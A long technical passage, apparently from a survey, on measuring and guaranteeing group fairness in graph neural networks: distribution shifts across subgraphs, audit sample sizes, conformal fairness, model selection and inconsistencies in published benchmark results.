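Each combination of group and label, such as creditworthy women, has its own distance. This distance has the same form as ε above, but it uses the network's learned representations and compares each test node only with training nodes from the same combination. C limits how quickly the classifier's output can change as the representation changes. A similar bound for the parity gap adds up one distance for each group.

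The proof first shows that the gap can change by no more than the total change in the four combinations' accuracies. Its second step, that each accuracy changes little if every test node has a similar training node, doesn't hold in general. Suppose a training graph has an eastern and a western district, each with half of the creditworthy women and half of the creditworthy men. The model approves everyone in the east and nobody in the west, so its equal opportunity gap is zero. In the test graph, every creditworthy woman is identical to a training node in the west, and every creditworthy man is identical to one in the east. Their distances are therefore zero, but the gap is 100 points.

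The proof doesn't cover such cases because it assumes that each training node represents the same number of test nodes. Ma and colleagues state this assumption, but Li and colleagues don't state it in their theorem. The proof also replaces yes-or-no decisions with the classifier's continuous outputs. Small distances therefore help, but they don't guarantee a small test gap unless the mix of nodes also stays similar.

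To measure the effect of a shift, Li and colleagues used an algorithm to divide the Bail and Credit graphs into communities and kept five large ones from each. For Bail, they trained on B0, which has 4,686 people, and tested on B1 to B4, which have between 1,193 and 2,395 each. For Credit, they trained on C0 and tested on C1 to C4. They also trained on Pokec-z and tested on Pokec-n. They calculated the gap for each test graph over all its nodes.

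The table shows average parity gaps over five runs, in percentage points. FairVGNN masks features that reveal the group, and RFR is a method for distribution shifts in independent data. Li and colleagues developed FatraGNN. EDITS required too many computing resources to train on Pokec-z.

| Test graph | Ordinary graph network | FairVGNN | EDITS | RFR | FatraGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 4.6 | 11.1 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
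| B2 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| B3 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| B4 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| C1 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| C2 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| C3 | 9.5 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| C4 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Pokec-n | 7.4 | 5.9 | – | 4.6 | 1.3 |

A method's gap depends heavily on the test graph. FairVGNN's gap is 1.0 points on C1 but 3.5 on C2, and on B1 it is more than twice that of a network with no fairness method. Testing on one graph is not enough to establish how fair a method will be on others.

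The table gives no fairness gaps for held-out nodes of B0, C0 or Pokec-z, so it can't establish that the shift made these methods less fair. The ordinary network's average gap over B1 to B4 is 7.2 points, close to the 7.4 that Zhu and colleagues found when they trained and tested on the full Bail graph. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the shift may have made the gap less predictable without increasing its average.

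The results also only partly fit the theory. The groups' average features differ by 0.17 in B0 but only 0.03 in B3, so the gap in B3 should be relatively small, but the ordinary network has its largest gap there. The evidence about neighbourhoods is stronger. Li and colleagues rewired B1 and B2 to vary the balance of groups within neighbourhoods. Most models were fairest when neighbourhoods contained both groups equally, and their equalised odds gaps grew as the balance worsened.

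### Training for graphs that don't exist yet

FatraGNN addresses the unknown test graph by training on generated graphs that make fairness difficult. It first rewires the training graph so that neighbourhoods become less balanced. During training, a generator changes the node features to make the current model as unfair as possible while keeping them close to the originals. The model then learns to give similar representations to nodes with the same group and label in the original and generated graphs, while adversarial training discourages it from encoding the group.

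FatraGNN had the smallest parity gap on eight of the nine test graphs, and its accuracy was usually the highest. On Pokec-n, it was 62.0% accurate, compared with 54.8% for the ordinary network. But some of the reported gaps can't be correct averages of absolute gaps. On B2, the average gap is 0.15 points with a standard deviation of 0.79, but five absolute gaps with that average can have a standard deviation of at most 0.34. Either the numbers contain an error or the average includes signed gaps. If it includes signed gaps, those in opposite directions partly cancelled, and the individual runs were less fair than the average suggests.

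The approach also assumes that a node's label relates to its features and edges in the same way in every graph. If people with the same income and contacts had a different risk of default in the new region, similar representations could lead to wrong decisions there, and more often for one group than for the other.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), from the FatraGNN team, acknowledge that FatraGNN struggles to generate realistic graphs and to keep different groups of nodes apart. Their follow-up, *AuCoGNN*, automates graph generation and adds a contrastive objective that accounts for the distances between different groups as well as between matching ones.

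*DANCE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from a different team, is designed to generate graphs that are challenging but unbiased. It creates artificial nodes by blending the representations of existing ones, giving priority to small groups that might otherwise have too little influence on training. It also alters the graph to produce difficult cases and trains the model to separate information about the group from information about the label. Both papers report better results than earlier methods. Like FatraGNN, though, these methods can prepare a model only for the kinds of shift that their generated data contain.

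A small sample from the new graph would reduce the guesswork. *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains* (2019) uses this approach for independent data, combining a large labelled dataset from the original domain with a small one from the target domain, including some sensitive attributes. The training objective penalises differences between the groups and between the two domains, because equal opportunity carries over when the relevant distributions are close. A bank entering a new region could do the same, but it would have to make some loans there and wait to see who repays them.

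## Can fairness on the test nodes be guaranteed?

A developer who promises fairness on the test nodes may be making any of three claims:

- The gap on these particular nodes is zero, because the method forces it to be.
- The gap is probably below some limit on other nodes that come from the same random draw.
- The gap will be small on nodes that join the graph later.

To guarantee a gap of zero, a developer has to know every node's group and adjust the same outputs that the gap measures. Kariotakis and Konar's FairProp layer does this for average predictions over the whole graph. A developer who knows the test nodes' groups could apply the same shift to those nodes alone, or approve the top 40% of each group among them. Either method would make the parity gap on the test nodes zero for any split, but the guarantee wouldn't extend to any other set of nodes. The developer can't do the same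 for equal opportunity without the test nodes' labels, which are withheld.

A probabilistic limit on unfairness requires a random sample of nodes that were not used to fit or choose the model. A claim about future nodes also requires an assumption about how they will resemble the present ones. Both kinds of guarantee are useful when the groups or labels of the relevant nodes are missing.

### A confidence interval from held-out nodes

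The simplest guarantee is a confidence interval. A bank sets aside a random sample of clients and doesn't use them for training, for choosing settings or for deciding when to stop. Once the model is final, the bank measures the signed gap on the sample and adds and subtracts

margin = 1.96 × √( p₀(1 − p₀)/m₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/m₁ ),

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of people sampled from each group. About 95% of samples give an interval that contains the true gap. The square root is the standard deviation of a chance gap when the population is much larger than the sample.

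If both positive rates are 0.5 and the groups are equally large, a margin of five points requires

m = 0.5 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 770 people per group,

or 1,540 in total. German Credit has only 1,000 clients. A random test set of 250, with about 172 and 78 people from the two groups, gives a margin of 13.4 points. An observed gap of zero is then compatible with a true gap of 13 points in either direction.

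If the bank only wants to know the gap among its 1,000 existing clients, the finite-population correction reduces the sample it needs, but it would still have to sample about 640 of them. It would also need a model trained on other people to avoid fairness overfitting.

Checking equal opportunity takes 1,100 people instead of 770 if 70% of each group is creditworthy, because the measure compares only creditworthy people. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, found that an audit of an income model needed about 1.6 times as many people to compare true positive rates as to check statistical parity.

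They also calculate how many people an audit needs to detect a gap that really exists. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, the total is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( σ₀²/w + σ₁²/(1 − w) ) / d².

Here w is the share of the sample from group 0, σ² is p(1 − p) for each group, and d is the amount by which the true gap exceeds the tolerated one. With rates near 0.5 and d = 0.05, an audit needs about 3,140 people if half come from each group. If only 9% come from the smaller group, as in a simple random sample of Credit, it needs about 9,600. Oversampling the smaller group therefore requires far fewer people than enlarging the whole sample.

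*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that auditing a group with only a few members may never provide conclusive evidence of bias, however large the observed gap. For example, if a model approves half of all applicants and rejects all four members of a small group, the probability of that happening by chance is 1/16, or about 6%, so the result isn't statistically significant at the 5% level.

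Intervals also show which conclusions could easily change. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) audited how numerical settings, such as lower precision, affect fairness results. A model passed if its fairness gap was below 0.05. In one comparison, changing the settings reversed six of the 17 verdicts whose 95% interval contained 0.05, and none of the 43 whose interval excluded it.

### Conformal prediction

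Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. It turns a model's output into a set of labels that contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The most common version needs a calibration set, which consists of labelled nodes that the model didn't train on, and has four steps:

1. Choose a score that measures how poorly a label fits the model's prediction. A simple choice is 1 minus the predicted probability of that label.
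2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n calibration nodes.
3. Sort these scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the acceptable share of misses.
4. For each test node, include every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

For example, nine calibration nodes might have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90. For 80% coverage, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.60. If the model gives a new user a 50% probability of working in retail, 42% in teaching and 8% in farming, the three scores are 0.50, 0.58 and 0.92. The prediction set is retail and teaching, whose scores are below the threshold.

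The method works because the test node's true score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking of all ten nodes. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, and in those cases the set contains the true label. This holds even for a very inaccurate model, though its sets will be large. Maneriker, Vadlamani and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction*, give the general result:

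1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal.

### Why message passing doesn't break the guarantee

The ranking argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering the nodes doesn't change the joint distribution of their scores. Exchangeable scores don't have to be independent. Cards drawn from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, even though each draw affects which cards can follow.

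On a graph, the test nodes' features and edges influence the model during training, so it isn't obvious that their scores are exchangeable with the calibration scores. *Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves that the two sets of scores are exchangeable in the transductive setting if the split is random and the model ignores the order in which the nodes are listed, as most graph neural networks do.

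The proof treats the graph, all the labels and the choice of training and validation nodes as fixed, so only the split of the remaining nodes into calibration and test nodes is random. Suppose Anna and Britta are neighbours, and a coin toss decides which of them is the calibration node and which is the test node. Training uses both women's features and edges but not their labels, so each woman's scores are the same whichever way the coin lands. The calibration scores are therefore a simple random sample from a fixed list, and it doesn't matter how strongly neighbours' scores depend on each other.

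Training nodes can't serve as calibration nodes, because the model has seen their labels, which usually makes their scores too low. A fairness method can also break the symmetry if it uses the sensitive attributes of the calibration nodes but not those of the test nodes. Anna's score may then depend on whether she is a calibration node or a test node.

The guarantee holds on average over random splits, but coverage varies from one split to another. Huang and colleagues derive the exact distribution of this coverage. With 250 calibration nodes, 250 test nodes and a 90% target, the standard deviation is about 2.7 points, so 86% coverage on one split would not be unusual. With 1,000 calibration nodes and a very large test set, the standard deviation is just under one point.

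In their experiments, Huang and colleagues aimed to cover 95% of the true labels. On the citation network PubMed, five methods without a guarantee covered only about 90%, while the conformal sets covered 95%. Using conformal prediction directly often gave large sets, with an average of 3.8 labels on the citation network Cora. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a second graph network, CF-GNN, to adjust the predictions and make the sets smaller. CF-GNN reduced the average on Cora to 1.8 labels without losing coverage.

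### Conformal fairness

A model can reach 90% coverage overall by covering 95% of a group of 800 people and only 70% of a group of 200. Mondrian calibration, an established remedy, uses a separate threshold for each group. But it requires each person's sensitive attribute at prediction time, which a lender may not have.

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness*, instead look for thresholds that apply to both groups and keep the difference between them small. For an advantaged label such as "good credit risk", the aim is

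| P(label in set | group 0) − P(label in set | group 1) | ≤ c,

where c is the largest acceptable difference. This is the conformal version of statistical parity. For equal opportunity, both probabilities cover only people whose true label is the advantaged one. The calibration nodes need known groups, but the test nodes don't.

The algorithm starts from the ordinary conformal threshold and tries higher values:

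1. For a candidate threshold λ, take the calibration nodes of each group. For equal opportunity, keep only those with the advantaged label.
2. Count how many of a group's n nodes have a score of at most λ for that label. Call this number k.
3. Place the group's coverage between k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/(n + 1).
4. Subtract the lowest lower limit of any group from the highest upper limit. Accept λ if the result is at most c for every advantaged label.
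5. Use the smallest accepted λ, which gives the smallest sets.

For example, a calibration set might contain 99 creditworthy women and 199 creditworthy men, with c = 0.1. At the first threshold, the prediction sets for 80 of the women and 180 of the men include "good credit risk". The limits are 0.80 to 0.81 for women and 0.90 to 0.905 for men. The difference could be as large as 0.105, which exceeds c, so the algorithm rejects the threshold. At a higher threshold, the counts rise to 88 and 186. The difference is at most 0.935 − 0.88 = 0.055, so the algorithm accepts. The threshold never falls below the ordinary conformal one, so overall coverage cannot decrease.

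However, the limits in step 3 are too narrow to guarantee the result. The formula k/(n + 1) gives the probability of scoring below the k-th calibration score when k is fixed in advance. Here λ is chosen first, so k varies by chance. If the true coverage of a group at λ is 90% and the calibration set contains 50 of its members, the limits include 90% only when k is exactly 45, which happens in fewer than one sample in five. The search makes this worse by favouring thresholds at which the measured difference is small by luck. A confidence interval computed from fresh labelled nodes after λ is chosen would avoid both errors.

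The same issue affects how much calibration data seems to be enough. *FedCF* (Srinivasan, Vadlamani and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to data held by K separate organisations. It shows that the framework needs at least 2K/c calibration points for each combination of group and advantaged label to avoid including every label in every set. With one organisation and c = 0.05, that is 40 calibration points. But at 90% coverage, a comparison of two groups of 40 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

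### Results on Credit and Pokec

Vadlamani and colleagues used 30% of the labelled nodes for training, 20% for validation, and 25% each for calibration and testing. On Pokec, they predicted which of four fields a person works in. On Credit, they predicted one of four education levels instead of whether a person defaults. They describe the sensitive attribute in Credit as age in one place and gender in another.

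The table shows results for a target coverage of 90%. For each label, we can measure how often it appears in the prediction sets of each group, then divide the lowest group's rate by the highest group's. The table gives this ratio for the label where it is worst, and the target ratio is 0.8. The simple score is 1 minus the predicted probability. Each row uses a single threshold for all labels.

| Graph and groups | Score | Ratio before | Ratio after | Set size before | Set size after |
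|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Simple | 0.252 | 0.793 | 2.27 | 2.62 |
| Credit | CF-GNN | 0.922 | 0.922 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Pokec-n, region | Simple | 0.803 | 0.814 | 2.30 | 2.43 |
| Pokec-n, region | CF-GNN | 0.916 | 0.918 | 3.17 | 3.19 |
| Pokec-n, region and gender | Simple | 0.716 | 0.785 | 2.34 | 2.97 |
| Pokec-n, region and gender | CF-GNN | 0.602 | 0.812 | 2.54 | 3.56 |

The largest gain is on Credit with the simple score, where the ratio more than tripled and the average set grew by about a third of a label. Using a separate threshold for each label reduced the set size slightly, to 2.56, and left the ratio unchanged. The base model used for Credit was one that ignores the edges, because it gave smaller sets than the graph networks. This fits Qian and colleagues' finding that the edges in German, Bail and Credit add little useful information.

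Combining region and gender on Pokec-n creates four groups, and fairness then requires much larger prediction sets. With CF-GNN, the average set grew to 3.56 of the four possible labels. A set that always contains all four labels would have a perfect ratio but provide no information.

Pokec-n has only about 2,200 calibration nodes, and splitting them by group and label leaves a few hundred or fewer in each part. With these four groups, the measured difference was slightly above the limit when c was 0.1. Vadlamani and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration sets but maintain that the guarantee still holds. The chance variation in k is a simpler explanation. Their results for gender alone are harder to use because the ratios for three of the five scores are identical to three decimals on Pokec-n and Pokec-z, although the set sizes differ. The identical ratios are probably a copying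 error.

### Fair sets and unfair decisions

Fair prediction sets can still lead to unfair decisions when a bank has to approve or reject each client. For example, if "good risk" is in the set for 90 of 100 women and 90 of 100 men, conformal statistical parity holds exactly. Among these people, however, 80 men and 40 women might have sets with only "good risk", while the other 10 men and 50 women have sets with both labels. If the bank approves only clients whose set excludes "bad risk", it approves 80 men and 40 women, a parity gap of 40 percentage points.

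Experiments with people show a similar problem. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave participants prediction sets to help them make decisions in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*. Sets with equal coverage across groups led to larger disparities in those decisions than sets with only overall coverage. Equalizing set sizes across groups reduced the disparities. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) likewise treats prediction sets as an intermediate tool and argues for judging fairness by outcomes.

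*Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that groups with the same coverage guarantee can still have unequal coverage in finer subdivisions of the population, and it adjusts the calibration to reduce these differences.

### When new nodes arrive

In the inductive setting, the bank computes its calibration scores before the test nodes exist. New nodes then send messages to old ones, which changes the old nodes' representations and scores. Because the threshold was computed on the smaller graph and a new client's score is computed on the larger one, the calibration and test scores are no longer exchangeable, even if the new clients are just like the old ones.

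*Conformal Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2024) solves this by recomputing the calibration scores on the current graph for each prediction, without retraining the model. If the nodes were equally likely to arrive in any order, an early calibration node and a late test node have the same relationship to the rest of the graph, so their scores on that graph are exchangeable again.

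They tested this with 20 calibration nodes per class and a 90% target. On the citation network CiteSeer, coverage with the old threshold was off target by 4.2 points, and recomputing the threshold reduced the error to 0.04 points. On a network of Amazon computer products, the error fell from 6.4 points to 0.3. The old threshold usually covered more labels than the target required, which made the sets larger than necessary.

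Assuming that nodes arrive in random order is restrictive. It rules out the shifts between regions or years that can change a fairness gap, and it implies a graph that is either empty or far denser than most real networks. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski therefore offer a second version of their method for graphs in which edges arrive in random order. Nodes with many edges tend to appear early in such a graph, so this version weights each calibration node by 1 divided by its number of edges. Errors were larger in this setting. On a co-authorship network of computer scientists, the weighted method missed the target by 3.0 points, compared with 7.8 for the old threshold.

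These results concern overall coverage. The same argument should work within each group if the nodes arrive in random order, but Vadlamani and colleagues leave fairness without exchangeability to future work.

Another approach drops the assumption and learns from mistakes. Xu, Lu and Giannakis (2026), in *Graph-Localized Coverage for Conformal Prediction on Inductive Graphs*, adjust the threshold q after every prediction:

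new q = q + η × (miss − α),

where miss is 1 if the set left out the true label and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005. One miss therefore cancels nine hits, which keeps the long-run share of misses near 10%, even if the graph changes in unpredictable ways. The error in this share shrinks in proportion to 1/√N over N predictions. A second adjustment passes each correction on to nodes with similar representations, so that errors don't concentrate in one part of the graph.

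Nodes with similar representations may belong to different sensitive groups, so this method doesn't guarantee equal coverage for women and men. A separate threshold for each group would bring coverage for both close to 90% over time, but only if the bank knew every new client's group. The method also needs the true label after each prediction, which a lender wouldn't have in time.

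## How should fairness on held-out nodes be measured?

Few fairness methods for graphs come with a guarantee, so most of the evidence about them comes from fairness gaps measured on test nodes. These gaps depend heavily on how researchers run the experiment. *FairGSE* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a parity gap of 1.7 points for an ordinary graph network on Pokec-n, with region as the sensitive attribute. For the same kind of network, dataset name and attribute, Qian and colleagues report 7.8 points and Dong and colleagues report 14.7. Accuracy was between 68% and 70% in all three cases. The differences between these reported gaps are larger than the effect of replacing the network with FairGNN, which lowered the gap by 2.1 points in the experiments of Qian and colleagues.

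### Should the method know the test nodes' groups?

In the transductive setting, a method can often use the sensitive attribute of every node, including the test nodes. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the test gap is meant to measure.

If a bank knows every client's gender when it makes decisions, there is a good case for letting the method use that information. The bank wants to treat these particular clients fairly, and an experiment that hides information the bank will have is less realistic. For example, FairProp's group averages include the test nodes, and a bank applying FairProp to its own clients would calculate them the same way.

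The argument against including test nodes in the fairness penalty is that the resulting test gap is not evidence of generalisation. Any model could reach a parity gap of zero on the test set by approving the same share of each group there, however unfair it is to other people. Penalising the parity gap over all nodes has a similar but less exact effect.

A simple check shows how much a method relies on this information:

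1. Delete the sensitive attribute of every test node, including any feature that repeats it. Do this before editing the graph, training the model or choosing settings.
2. Keep the test nodes' other features and their edges. If the method needs a group for every node, estimate the missing ones with a model trained on the remaining nodes.
3. Save the final predictions, and only then use the true attributes to calculate the test gap.
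4. Run the method again on the same splits with the attributes visible, and compare the two test gaps.

FairGNN and FairGI, the method of Zhan and colleagues, already handle missing attributes by estimating them. FairGI then applies its group fairness penalties to the estimated groups. FairProp would need a similar estimator to go through the check.

The test gap will usually be larger when the attributes are hidden, because the estimator makes mistakes. Suppose the average scores of two groups differ by D, and the method calculates the right shifts from nodes whose groups it knows. It then applies them to test nodes, but the estimator assigns a share e of each group to the wrong one. These people move in the wrong direction, so the shifts close only (1 − 2e)D of the gap and leave

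remaining test gap = 2eD.

If the estimator is wrong for 10% of people and its mistakes are unrelated to the scores, a gap of ten points falls to two instead of zero. On Pokec-z, about 95% of edges join users from the same region, so an estimator should rarely be wrong about region, and hiding users' regions may make little difference. Gender may be much harder to infer from someone's friends.

### Choosing which version of the model to test

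A network changes with every training epoch, and the researcher has to choose one version to test. Qian and colleagues compared three rules from earlier work:

- Fairness with minimum performance: discard epochs whose accuracy or AUC is below a preset threshold, then choose the one with the smallest fairness gaps. The FairGNN code uses this rule.
- Validation loss: choose the epoch with the lowest loss on the validation nodes.
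- Validation AUC: choose the epoch with the highest AUC on the validation nodes.

The choice can distort comparisons between methods. Agarwal and colleagues, who introduced the German Credit graph, also introduced NIFTY, which trains a network to give a node similar representations when its sensitive attribute changes. They compared NIFTY with FairGNN, but selected NIFTY models by validation loss and FairGNN models by validation AUC.

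Qian and colleagues applied all three rules to NIFTY on German Credit. The last column of the table is estimated from the other figures.

| Selection rule | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | Parity gap (points) | Clients approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness with minimum performance | 69.2 | 81.4 | 2.58 | about 95% |
| Validation loss | 69.2 | 80.3 | 8.16 | about 86% |
| Validation AUC | 61.6 | 68.6 | 5.55 | about 52% |

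The estimate uses the definition

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + errors),

where TP is the number of correct positive predictions. The accuracies fit a test set of 250 clients, about 175 of whom should be good credit risks. In the top row, an accuracy of 69.2% means 173 correct predictions and 77 errors, and the F1 score then implies that TP is 168. The model therefore rejected only five bad risks correctly and approved about 70 others, for a total of about 238 approvals.

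The smallest gap comes from a model that approves nearly everyone. At these approval rates, a model with no whole-graph gap would still show average gaps of about 2, 3 and 5 points on held-out nodes by chance, so only the 8.16-point gap is clearly above chance.

The ranking of the rules isn't stable either. Qian and colleagues' appendix has another set of results for NIFTY on German Credit, with gaps of 1.67, 1.09 and 6.86 points for the same three rules. Validation loss now has the smallest gap instead of the largest, and they don't explain the difference. The choice of rule mattered much less for FairGNN on Pokec-n, where the gap varied from 8.1 to 9.0 points.

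*Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* measured the effect more broadly. It combined eight methods with four types of graph network and three stopping rules, which chose the epoch with the best accuracy, the best F1 score, or the best value of

accuracy + F1 − 0.5 × (parity gap + equal opportunity gap).

On Credit and Bail, the stopping rule accounted for 38% of the variation in the parity gap but only 2% of the variation in accuracy, so a researcher who looks only at accuracy could easily miss how much the rule matters. The rule accounted for 15% of the variation in the parity gap on the Pokec graphs and 47% on the knowledge graphs.

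### A common selection rule and its weaknesses

Qian and colleagues propose a single rule for all methods:

1. After each epoch, measure accuracy, AUC, F1 and both fairness gaps on the validation nodes.
2. Find the highest accuracy, the highest AUC and the highest F1 over all epochs.
3. Consider the epochs that reach at least 95% of each maximum, and choose the one with the smallest sum of the two gaps.
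4. Lower the threshold to 94%, then 93%, 92%, 91% and 90%. Each time, switch to another eligible epoch if its sum is smaller.

Using the same rule for every method is a clear improvement, and thresholds that depend on the model's own best results are easier to transfer between datasets than fixed ones. But as printed, the algorithm gives the same result as a single threshold of 90%, except possibly when there are ties. This is because every epoch that passes a stricter threshold, such as 95%, also passes at 90%, and the algorithm always switches to a fairer epoch when it finds one.

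Choosing the fairest epoch can also overfit the validation set, especially a small one. For example, two versions of a model on German Credit might have whole-graph gaps of two and eight points. With 250 randomly chosen validation clients and an approval rate of 70%, the sampling error in each gap would have a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the two errors are independent, the less fair version will have the smaller validation gap about 27% of the time.

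As with training gaps, the smallest validation gap becomes less informative as the number of candidates grows. If 20 versions all have a whole-graph gap of zero, and independent errors of the same size, the smallest validation gap averages only about 0.3 points, while the chosen version's test gap still averages about four. Successive epochs make similar predictions, so a run of 1,000 epochs provides far fewer than 1,000 independent chances to find a small gap. Researchers usually also try many hyperparameter settings, which adds more chances.

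The test gap doesn't have this selection bias, provided that the researcher doesn't use the test nodes to choose anything.

### When everyone gets the same prediction

A model that gives everyone a positive prediction has a parity gap and an equal opportunity gap of zero on any set of nodes. Its fairness carries over perfectly, but the model is useless. It can still have respectable scores if most labels are positive. With a positive share of π,

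accuracy = π and F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

On German Credit, both values are close to FairGNN's scores in the experiments of Qian and colleagues, so FairGNN probably approved nearly everyone in most runs. Its parity gap averaged 1.8 points with a standard deviation of 3.15, so one of the five runs must have had a gap above six points, while the other four had very small gaps.

The pattern is even clearer for the ordinary neural network that Qian and colleagues trained on Credit without using the edges. They report averages and standard deviations over five runs:

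| Measure | Reported result | Four runs | Fifth run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 76.91 ± 1.94 | 77.88 | 73.03 |
| F1 (%) | 86.32 ± 2.48 | 87.56 | 81.36 |
| Parity gap (points) | 2.26 ± 4.51 | 0 | 11.3 |
| Equal opportunity gap (points) | 1.78 ± 3.56 | 0 | 8.9 |

The last two columns are a reconstruction. The values for the four runs are exactly those of a model that predicts positive for every client. Together with the fifth run, they reproduce every reported average and standard deviation, apart from rounding, so a coincidence seems very unlikely.

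Qian and colleagues conclude that the ordinary network is both fairer and more accurate than the fairness methods on this dataset, but most of its advantage seems to come from runs that made the same prediction for every client. Their rule for choosing an epoch may have encouraged this. On Credit, a constant prediction easily passes the accuracy and F1 thresholds, and its fairness gaps sum to zero, the smallest possible total.

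The AUC threshold doesn't prevent this, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks people, not on the cut-off. The network's AUC on Credit was 71.4%. The FairGNN model that gave no basketball player a correct positive prediction had an AUC of 79.8%, the highest of the four versions Qian and colleagues compared.

Ye and colleagues recommend reporting the false positive rate, the share of people with a negative label who receive a positive prediction. The table shows some of their results on Credit, followed by the results of always predicting positive, for comparison. FairSIN tries to cancel out group information with features of neighbours from the other group, and FairGP uses a transformer. FairGSE, which Ye and colleagues developed, changes edge weights to balance the messages that nodes receive from the two groups.

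| Method | Accuracy (%) | False positive rate (%) | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graph network | 75.7 | 46.0 | 14.6 |
| EDITS | 73.4 | 42.7 | 11.5 |
| FairGSE | 75.1 | 41.5 | 5.1 |
| FairGP | 78.0 | 84.7 | 0.7 |
| FairSIN | 77.9 | 99.8 | 0.5 |
| Constant positive prediction | 77.9 | 100 | 0 |

FairSIN's accuracy and F1 score match those of a constant prediction to two decimals. If the test set contains a quarter of the clients, FairSIN correctly gave a negative prediction to only about four of the roughly 1,660 people who should have received one. It would still be the best method in the table if methods were ranked by parity gap alone. FairGSE has a larger gap than FairSIN but is much better at telling clients apart, and it is fairer and produces fewer false positives than the ordinary network.

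A nearly constant model is hard to recognise without the false positive rate or the F1 score. *FairGC* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compresses a graph into a small set of artificial nodes and trains a model on those. On Credit, it reports a parity gap of 0.2 points and an accuracy of 77.94%, only 0.06 points above that of a constant prediction. Accuracy alone can't show whether the model is nearly constant or makes many negative predictions that are right about as often as they are wrong.

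Random predictions also look fair. In the experiments of Dong and colleagues, CrossWalk had a parity gap of 0.35 points on German Credit, but its AUC was 51.4%, when random guessing would give 50%. CrossWalk learns representations from random walks that it steers across group boundaries, and it ignores the clients' features. Dong and colleagues recommend it and the similar method FairWalk when fairness matters much more than accuracy, but on German Credit its predictions would be about as useful as random ones.

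### How current studies measure gaps

The table compares six protocols. A dash means that the paper doesn't give the information in its description of the experiments.

| Study | Training / validation / test (%) | Runs | What changes between runs | Nodes covered by the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | – | 3 | – | – |
| Qian and colleagues | – | 5 | Random seed | Test nodes (implied) |
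| *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* | 60 / 20 / 20 | 5 | Split | – |
| Ye and colleagues | 50 / 25 / 25, or fewer training labels | – | – | – |
| Gao and colleagues | – | – | – | Test nodes |
| Kariotakis and Konar | – | 20 | – | – |

Only Gao and colleagues state that they calculate gaps on the test set. The others may well do the same, but FairProp's zero gaps in regression show why readers can't assume so. None of the six has a main results table that lists both training and test gaps, so their results can't show whether fairness carried over.

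Changing the random seed isn't a substitute for changing the split. A new seed gives the network different starting weights, while a new split changes who is in the test set. If a study uses K splits and trains J models on each, the variance of the average signed gap is

σ²(split) / K + σ²(seed) / (KJ).

If the gap on German Credit has a standard deviation of 5.4 points between splits and 3 points between seeds, the average of 20 models trained with different seeds on one split still has a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. Training the 20 models on different splits, with one seed each, reduces it to 1.4. The single-split design can also look more precise than it is, because its results vary only with the seed.

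Even the reported averages can be ambiguous. Dong and colleagues define the parity gap as an absolute value and list 0.18 ± 1.78 for EDITS on German Credit, but three absolute gaps averaging 0.18 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.31. As with FatraGNN, either the numbers contain an error or the average includes signed gaps. The same problem affects the smallest gaps on both Pokec graphs, so we can't tell which method was fairest on three of the seven graphs. According to its text, the knowledge-graph benchmark reports variances, which readers could easily mistake for the standard deviations in other papers.

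### One name, several datasets

Recidivism has two versions, with 18,876 and 6,172 defendants, and Pokec-n has at least two. Some papers use the name Pokec-n for a graph with 66,569 nodes. The knowledge-graph benchmark calls that graph Pokec-n-Large and uses Pokec-n for one with 6,185 nodes.

The number of nodes isn't enough to identify a dataset, either. Both versions of Credit have 30,000 nodes, but Qian and colleagues list 1,421,858 edges and the knowledge-graph benchmark lists 304,754. Part of the difference probably comes from how they count edges. For Bail, the benchmark's figure is exactly twice that of Qian and colleagues plus one edge per node, which suggests that it counts each edge in both directions and adds an edge from every node to itself. If it counts Credit's edges in the same way, its graph has 137,377 edges without the duplicates and self-loops, less than a tenth of the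 number Qian and colleagues list. Clients would then have a mean of about nine neighbours instead of 95, so message passing would average over very different sets of people.

Labels can differ as well. An ordinary graph network was 70% accurate on the 66,569-node graph in Qian and colleagues' experiments but 89% accurate on Pokec-n-Large, which suggests that the two studies predict different things or use different labelled users. Only 6,299 nodes in Pokec-n-Large have both a label and a sensitive attribute. If the 20% test set comes from these nodes, it contains about 1,260 people rather than 13,000, and chance has a much larger effect than the size of the graph suggests.

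### A protocol for reporting fairness

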